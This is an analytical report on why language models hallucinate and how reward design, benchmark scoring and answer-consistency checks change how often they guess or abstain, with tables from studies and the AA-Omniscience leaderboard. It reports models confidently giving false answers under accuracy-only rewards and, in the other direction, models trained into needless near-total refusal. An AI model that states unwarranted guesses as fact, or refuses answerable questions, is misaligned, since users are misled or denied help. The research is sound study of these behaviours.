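A common suspect is the reward. Suppose training gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Then the average rewards are

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstain: 0

A guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever its probability p of being right is above zero. A birthday picked at random, for example, scores 1/365 on average instead of zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess beats abstaining whatever the model's beliefs, because if one of a finite number of possible answers is right, at least one of them must have a probability above zero.

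Now subtract a penalty L for a wrong answer and keep abstaining at 0. A guess earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

With L = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With L = 3, the threshold is 75%.

| Confidence | Average reward for guessing, L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

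The same arithmetic can rank finished models, and public tests could use it too. On PersonQA, o3 beats o1 by 59 to 47 if wrong answers carry no penalty (L = 0). With L = 1, o1 leads by 31 to 26, and with L = 3 it leads by −1 to −40. The two models tie when L is about 0.71.

*KARL* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards tends to raise confidence and reduce abstention, as this argument predicts. But the system card's account of o3's training doesn't describe the rewards, so they are only a plausible reason for its extra guesses. Learning to guess at competition maths problems also doesn't necessarily make a model guess at birthdays.

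### Recalled facts after different kinds of training

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 open reasoning models with versions that don't reason. The models answered SimpleQA and TriviaQA questions from memory, without any documents. The results depended on how developers had trained the models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the three groups.

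| Training | Comparison | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
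| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |

The five models in the third group learned to reason only by supervised fine-tuning, mostly on the written reasoning of stronger models. Each model's average accuracy on the two tests fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, although accuracy can also fall because a model abstains or doesn't finish its answer. This matters most for the models trained by reinforcement learning alone. DeepMath-Zero sometimes got stuck in endless loops. When asked for a line of dialogue from *House of the Dragon*, it repeated the same invented quotation until it reached its length limit. It repeated a flawed line of thought in 17.8% of its wrong answers on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. In another 4.6%, its final answer didn't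 match the reasoning before it. So part of the drop from 54.5% to 34.4% on TriviaQA comes from failing to finish or report an answer, and may have little to do with false facts.

The groups also had different baselines. The three models trained only by reinforcement learning are compared with base models, but in the first group only GLM-4-Z1-32B is. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4-Z1-9B are compared with models that had already been tuned, and the two Qwen3-32B results come from the same weights. The Qwen3-32B comparison therefore measures the effect of reasoning before answering, not the effect of training. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) makes a related objection, that data, rewards and optimisation all change together between these pipelines. Yao and colleagues themselves call for an experiment with stricter controls.

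They also measured calibration on TriviaQA, taking the agreement between ten repeated answers as the model's confidence. The expected calibration error fell from 14.6 to 12.0 points for GLM-4-Z1-32B and rose by 4.2 points for DeepMath-Zero. In another experiment, they tried to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be right, and the results seemed to show that some pipelines destroy this information. But nine of the ten printed results are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which looks like a copying error, so I would give this experiment no weight.

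Longer reasoning doesn't seem to cause extra false answers. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests what models do when they lack the relevant knowledge, reasoning models had higher hallucination rates than other models. But GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. *HalluWorld* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated grid world, where models don't have to recall facts. GPT-5.5's error rate there stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% whether reasoning was off or at its highest setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly, from 7.2% to 8.1%. If reasoning models do invent more, their training is a more likely cause than the length of their reasoning.

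### Refusals lost in maths training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Two of the models had already been tuned to follow instructions. They then measured how often each model replied "I don't know" to questions with no answer. The rate fell for all four models on all three sets of such questions. On unanswerable maths word problems, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%.

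To fix this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They made these by having OpenAI's o3-mini take a real problem and remove a condition or make it vague, such as the range of numbers that a set is drawn from. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an original problem, 1 for "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. The table compares ordinary training with training on the mixed set.

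| Model | Refused: unanswerable maths | Refused: unanswerable factual questions | Right: GSM8K (school maths) | Right: AMC 2023 (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

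The competition test has only 40 problems, so those drops are rough estimates, even though each figure averages eight runs. Accuracy fell further when more of the training problems were unanswerable. With half the training set unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across the maths tests fell from about 55% to 45%. The labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's modified problems and found that about 87% were properly unanswerable.

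The factual column is surprising because the models saw only maths in training. Its questions come from a set called SelfAware and are ones that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, so they resemble the question about the bridge crossing Egypt more than a question about a real birthday. All the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so it can't show whether a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions would still give the birthdays it knows. The reward also doesn't discourage guessing at a real birthday that the model doesn't know, because that question has an answer and "I don't know" would earn 0, the same as a wrong date.

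*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found no such loss on hard maths after similar training, and even slight gains. But it counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, which hides occasional needless refusals. Maths training can also affect other kinds of task. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on school maths made models more likely to hallucinate the use of software tools, which involves neither maths nor recalled facts.

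### Credit for "I don't know"

The best evidence on recalled facts comes from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared two rewards while keeping the rest of the training method the same. It took two models that Meta and Alibaba had already tuned and trained them on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One version got +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. The other, called TruthRL, got +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

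The table shows average results over CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, with no documents supplied. I calculated the abstentions from the other two columns.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Supervised, real answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
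| Supervised, "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| TruthRL, abstaining scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

When abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer, abstentions almost disappeared. Llama's accuracy rose by 4.6 points, and its rate of false answers rose by 10.2 points. The threshold argument predicts this trade-off, and here it occurred on recalled facts.

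TruthRL cut Llama's false answers from 53.1% to 20.5% and lowered its accuracy by only 1.1 points. Qwen's accuracy fell by 4.1 points. It is fairer to compare TruthRL with reinforcement learning aimed only at accuracy, which shows how accurate the same training could have made the models. In that comparison, accuracy with TruthRL was 5.7 points lower for Llama and 10 points lower for Qwen. The paper's best-known figure, a fall in false answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a test in which Llama could read retrieved documents.

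The training method explains how the change in reward takes effect. The model samples a group of answers to each question, and the program scores each answer by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a group contains three wrong dates and one "I don't know". If all four get −1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If abstaining gets 0, the average is −0.75, so training makes the abstention more likely and the wrong dates less likely. More generally, an abstention scores above average whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the 50% threshold for L = 1.

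If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining *a*, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues tried three values of *a* with Llama on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
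| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The last row is equivalent to L = 3. Moving from the middle row to the last cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points, which is worthwhile only if a false answer does more harm than a correct answer does good. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the size of this reward controls the trade-off and that larger models lose less accuracy.

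The thresholds describe the best policy, but training may not reach it. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search for answers, a reward of 0.05 for refusing led to 99.9% refusals when reinforcement learning began without a supervised stage. If a wrong answer earned 0 there, guessing should still have earned more on average than refusing at any confidence above 5%. This probably happened because a model that starts out mostly wrong soon learns to refuse, and then no longer gives the correct answers whose rewards would train it to answer.

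TruthRL avoided this and carried over well to school maths, where it abstained on 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% for the untrained model. A model given supervised training on "I don't know" labels abstained on 91.3% of the same problems, although nothing in its factual training called for that. Using the labels in reinforcement learning, with +1 for abstaining on every question the original model had failed in 256 attempts, made TruthRL slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the labels go out of date as the model changes.

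### Credit for an honest percentage

A model could instead answer every question and attach a probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and its reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it then comes to p². A model that is 60% sure of a date earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing its most likely answer.

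Some scoring rules lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that gives its best answer a 30% chance of being right would score higher by choosing an answer it gives no chance and reporting zero confidence. In a toy prediction task, a model trained this way learned to do so and its accuracy fell to 0%, although the same penalty did not make accuracy collapse on real questions.

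The main experiment trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which come with paragraphs to read. Six other tests followed.

| Version | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

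The base model does badly on this test, unlike the base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, because this test uses the model's stated confidence instead of repeated sampling. When trained with a reward for correctness alone, the model reported 90–100% confidence in almost every answer.

In a separate run on maths problems, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy, against 72.9% with the ordinary reward, and reduced the calibration error from 26 points to 10. On five tests outside maths, it lowered accuracy from 52.5% to 50.9% and the error from 49 points to 25. RLCR lost little accuracy, and its calibration improved most clearly on the kind of task used in training. The evidence for recalled facts is weaker, because the averages for the other tests combine SimpleQA and TriviaQA with science and common-sense questions and, in the first run, maths questions too.

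Damani and colleagues also trained a version that got half credit for abstaining. When they required it to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 31 points, compared with 3 for RLCR. The half-credit reward trains a model only to judge whether its confidence is above or below one threshold, whereas a percentage lets each user choose a threshold. If a false date does a user three times as much harm as a correct one does good, that user could ignore every answer with a confidence below 75%. But on unfamiliar kinds of question, RLCR's percentages were still off by 21 points on average, so that cutoff would let through many false answers or discard many true ones.

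## How often current models answer when they do not know

Developers rarely release the base model behind a commercial chatbot, so outsiders can't compare the leading models of 2026 before and after tuning, but they can measure how often the finished models give false answers. The most detailed regularly published figures on recalled facts come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

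### What AA-Omniscience asks

The first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields like law, health, business and software engineering. One question was which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 court case (the answer is Faulkner County). A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many labs to make sure they were hard, so error rates will be higher than on everyday questions. They acknowledge that GPT-5's wording might favour OpenAI's models.

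The models get no documents or search tools. Their instructions tell them to say clearly if they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Few chatbot users add such an instruction, so models may guess more often in ordinary use.

Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and a reply of "25" counts as partly correct. When asked who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, a model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. That reply counts as not attempted, although Ginet is the right answer.

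Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy, the conditional error rate (with partly correct answers counted among the failures) and a net score:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% sure. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models tested at launch. The most cautious of these still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

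A model that declined every question would also have a conditional error rate of 0%. On one later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The conditional rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. Multiplying the conditional rate by (1 − accuracy) gives the share of all questions that the model gets wrong.

### Scores on the first version

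The table shows results on the original version of the test. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Date | Accuracy | Conditional error rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | ≈22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | ≈49% | ≈31% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | ≈39% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | ≈49% |
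| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 56% | 88% | ≈39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 37% | 96% | ≈60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | ≈43% | 94% | ≈53% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 57% | 86% | ≈37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, updated | July 2026 | 37% | 84% | ≈53% |

GPT-5.5 and the updated DeepSeek V4 Flash have similar conditional rates, but GPT-5.5 got far fewer questions wrong because it knew more of the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the fewest wrong answers and the fewest right answers in the table. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro then ranked first on both accuracy and net score, although Artificial Analysis (2025) measured its conditional rate at 88%.

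*Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev, pointed out how widely the conditional rates varied. It listed 28% for GLM-5.2 (an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai), 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) had published the same figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The GLM-5.2 figure is less certain because it comes only from the blog's reading of the leaderboard.

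The blog attributes the high rates to model size, arguing that huge models never learned to say "I don't know". DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash, is a counterexample. It has 284 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.2, but its rate was 96%. Jackson and colleagues had also found that larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower conditional rates.

### Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2%

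In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the test, with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected some others and added new ones. Artificial Analysis warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Removing questions that every model gets right lowers accuracy but doesn't change the conditional rate, because that rate excludes right answers. But the new questions and a new grading model could change both measures.

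Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Google's model had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* supports this figure, showing 4% for the model at its medium setting. Voss describes it as the rate "on factual questions", but it measures wrong answers as a share of only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Because Gemini 4 Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

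Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference means it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which is 57% of the questions it didn't get right, or between 51% and 63% given the rounding in the published scores.

| Version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ≈12% | ≈9% | ≈57% |
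| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | ≈45–66% | ≈1–2% | ≈33–53% | 4% |

The upper limit of 66% for Gemini comes from the ranking by net score. Three settings of Fable 5.2 take the top three places, and the lowest of them has 64 points, so Gemini can't have scored more than 64.

Fable 5.2 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also more wrong ones, so the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer cancels out L right ones, Gemini comes out ahead once L passes a threshold, which is between 1.2 and 3.5 depending on Gemini's exact accuracy. Fable is the better choice for a reader who wants a first lead and will check it anyway, but Gemini may be better for someone filling in dates that nobody will check.

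### What the developers changed

On the first version of the test, the conditional rates of Google's and OpenAI's models fell sharply from one model to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points below Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Astra therefore answered at least 40% fewer questions wrongly than Sol, whatever Sol's accuracy was.

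These results don't show that tuning caused the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. A better base model could have more of the answers and a clearer internal signal of which ones it lacks.

DeepSeek's update to V4 Flash comes closer to a controlled comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the July version had the same number of parameters and the same accuracy, 37%, while its conditional rate fell by 11 points to 84%. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes the update as a fine-tune. If so, further tuning replaced wrong answers with abstentions or partly right answers on about 7% of all questions, with no net loss of right answers. As in the invented comparison near the start, changes in opposite directions on individual questions could cancel out in these totals.

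The update also greatly improved the model's results on practical work tasks, so the lower rate may be a side effect of training aimed at something else. At 84%, the model still usually answers when it doesn't know.

The scores suggest that how much a model knows and how often it abstains depend partly on different things. Accuracy rises with size, while the tendency to guess varies widely among models of every size and can change when accuracy doesn't. This fits the experiments on small open models, where the reward for "I don't know" controlled how often they abstained. It is still an inference that tuning caused the change in Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

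### Asking the same question twice

A developer can also reduce false answers without changing the model's weights. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to do this in February 2026, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

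The paper gives accuracy and net scores, from which the other shares follow.

| Model | One answer: right | Wrong | Abstained | Two answers compared: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

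For GPT-5, the check removed wrong answers to 30% of the questions and right answers to 7%. The model's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, but its net score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Accuracy also fell and the net score rose for the other three models, so a developer's decision to adopt the check would depend on which measure they used.

With the check, GPT-5 still answered 14% of the questions wrongly, because its two answers can agree and both be false. The check also needs three runs of the model instead of one.

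#### Stating the scoring in the prompt

In the second part of the experiment, Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each question, an approach they call an "open rubric". In one version, they told the model that only correct answers earned credit, so it should guess if unsure. In another, they gave half credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as deducting one point for a wrong answer.

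| Model | Accuracy, told to guess: one answer → two | Net score, abstaining rewarded: one answer → two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check improved both measures for every model, but it worked differently for the accuracy results. The instructions there were never to abstain, so the program had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in accuracy therefore come from the second attempt and aren't evidence that abstaining leaves accuracy unchanged. Based on these results, a developer could keep the check without losing accuracy, provided the system can detect when wrong answers aren't penalized.

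Even without the check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But models followed the rule poorly when the penalty for a wrong answer was larger. Under rules equivalent to losing three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Do accuracy-only tests select for guessing?

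In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The researchers compare such answers to students' guesses on a hard exam, and say that the usual tests keep language models "always in exam mode".

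Their argument has three steps:

1. Most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know".
2. Under such scoring, a guess always has a better expected score than an abstention, as the earlier threshold calculation showed.
3. Developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they tend to keep the versions that guess.

The researchers first examined ten tests from well-known leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. Its graders use a ten-point scale, on which a reply that doesn't help the user earns 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing some false statements can earn 5 or 6.

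The third step has less direct support. The experiment shows which version of a system would score higher on accuracy, but not that any company rejected a more truthful version because it scored lower. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are evidence that companies can sharply reduce guessing while accuracy tests remain common. New scoring may have encouraged this. AA-Omniscience had penalised wrong answers since November 2025, and Kalai and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as a source for the net score. The timing alone can't show whether these scores influenced anyone's training.

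#### A score that can punish right answers

Changing the scoring can also create new problems. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its overall Intelligence Index, with accuracy counting for 10% of the total and the conditional rate (subtracted from 1) for 5%. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered 100 of the questions it had declined, its accuracy would rise by 3.3 points, adding about 0.33 to the index. But its roughly 360 wrong answers would be divided by 530 failures instead of 630, raising the conditional rate from 57% to 68% and subtracting about 0.54 from the index. The model would lose about 0.2 points overall, despite giving more correct answers and no additional wrong ones.

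This happens because a right answer shrinks the denominator of the conditional rate. The net score avoids this problem because a right answer always adds the same amount. It would be a better basis for choosing between models, though its one-point penalty won't suit every use.

#### Users who never state a threshold

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify how sure a model should be before it answers. A test with a stated rule measures whether a model can follow that rule, but a model that follows it perfectly could still guess freely in ordinary conversation. Tests with and without the rule can give very different results. Grok 4's net score was 0.22 with the rule and 0.02 without it.

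A developer could partly solve this by adding a rule to a product's hidden instructions. A medical service might require the model to be 90% confident before answering, while a trivia game might set no minimum. For a general chatbot, the developer has to choose a default without knowing how much harm an error would do. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. Measuring this default still requires tests without a stated rule.

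#### What abstentions cost

A cautious model can withhold useful answers, and how much is lost depends on how often those answers would have been right. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered more SimpleQA questions but got only about one in eleven of the extra ones right.

Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess. It had originally declined to answer about a third of the questions, so roughly one in four of the withheld answers would have been right. That is too few to justify guessing under the net score, but a user who can quickly check an answer might still want to see it.

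Comparing two answers removed more right answers, especially for Grok 4, whose accuracy fell by 13 points. But its rate of wrong answers fell by 32 points, so the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That threshold is about 0.2 for GPT-5 and about 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, the least favourable case. The check would be less worthwhile on everyday questions, where a model is usually right and there are fewer errors to remove.

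### Follow-up questions and web search

*HalluHard* (2026) tests conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming, whereas SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test one short answer at a time. It starts from 950 questions, and another language model, playing the user, adds two follow-ups to each. *HalluHard* checks the claims in the replies and counts a claim as a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails the check.

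Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30%, the lowest of any system tested, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 38.2% with search. Search can supply a missing date or court case, but the model still has to find the right page and report its contents accurately.

These rates are not comparable with the conditional rates on AA-Omniscience. *HalluHard* also uses difficult subjects, and developers have since replaced the models in these results. The rates therefore do not measure the share of false statements in an average conversation in late 2026.

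The test is designed to capture errors that build up during a conversation, as they did when Bing kept repeating that the year was 2022. *HalluHard* reports that the rate depends on the reply's position in the conversation, the model's capacity, its reasoning effort and the type of question. But the conversations are short, with only three replies, and the overall rates reflect both earlier errors and the difficulty of the questions. Asking the same follow-up questions in fresh conversations would help separate the two.

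### Different answers on different days

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks to test their consistency. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which Full Fact published in October 2026, covers simple factual queries and contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers marked the replies by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

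Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and in one of these a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. With only 22 questions, the study is more useful for finding kinds of error than for estimating how common they are. The changes from day to day may not come from the model's weights, because a company can change the software, the instructions or the model itself at any time.

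When a chatbot's answer varies between days, a user can notice the inconsistency only by asking more than once. The other main errors Full Fact found would be harder to catch this way. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A model can repeat errors like these every time, so getting the same wrong answer twice would make it look more reliable than it is.
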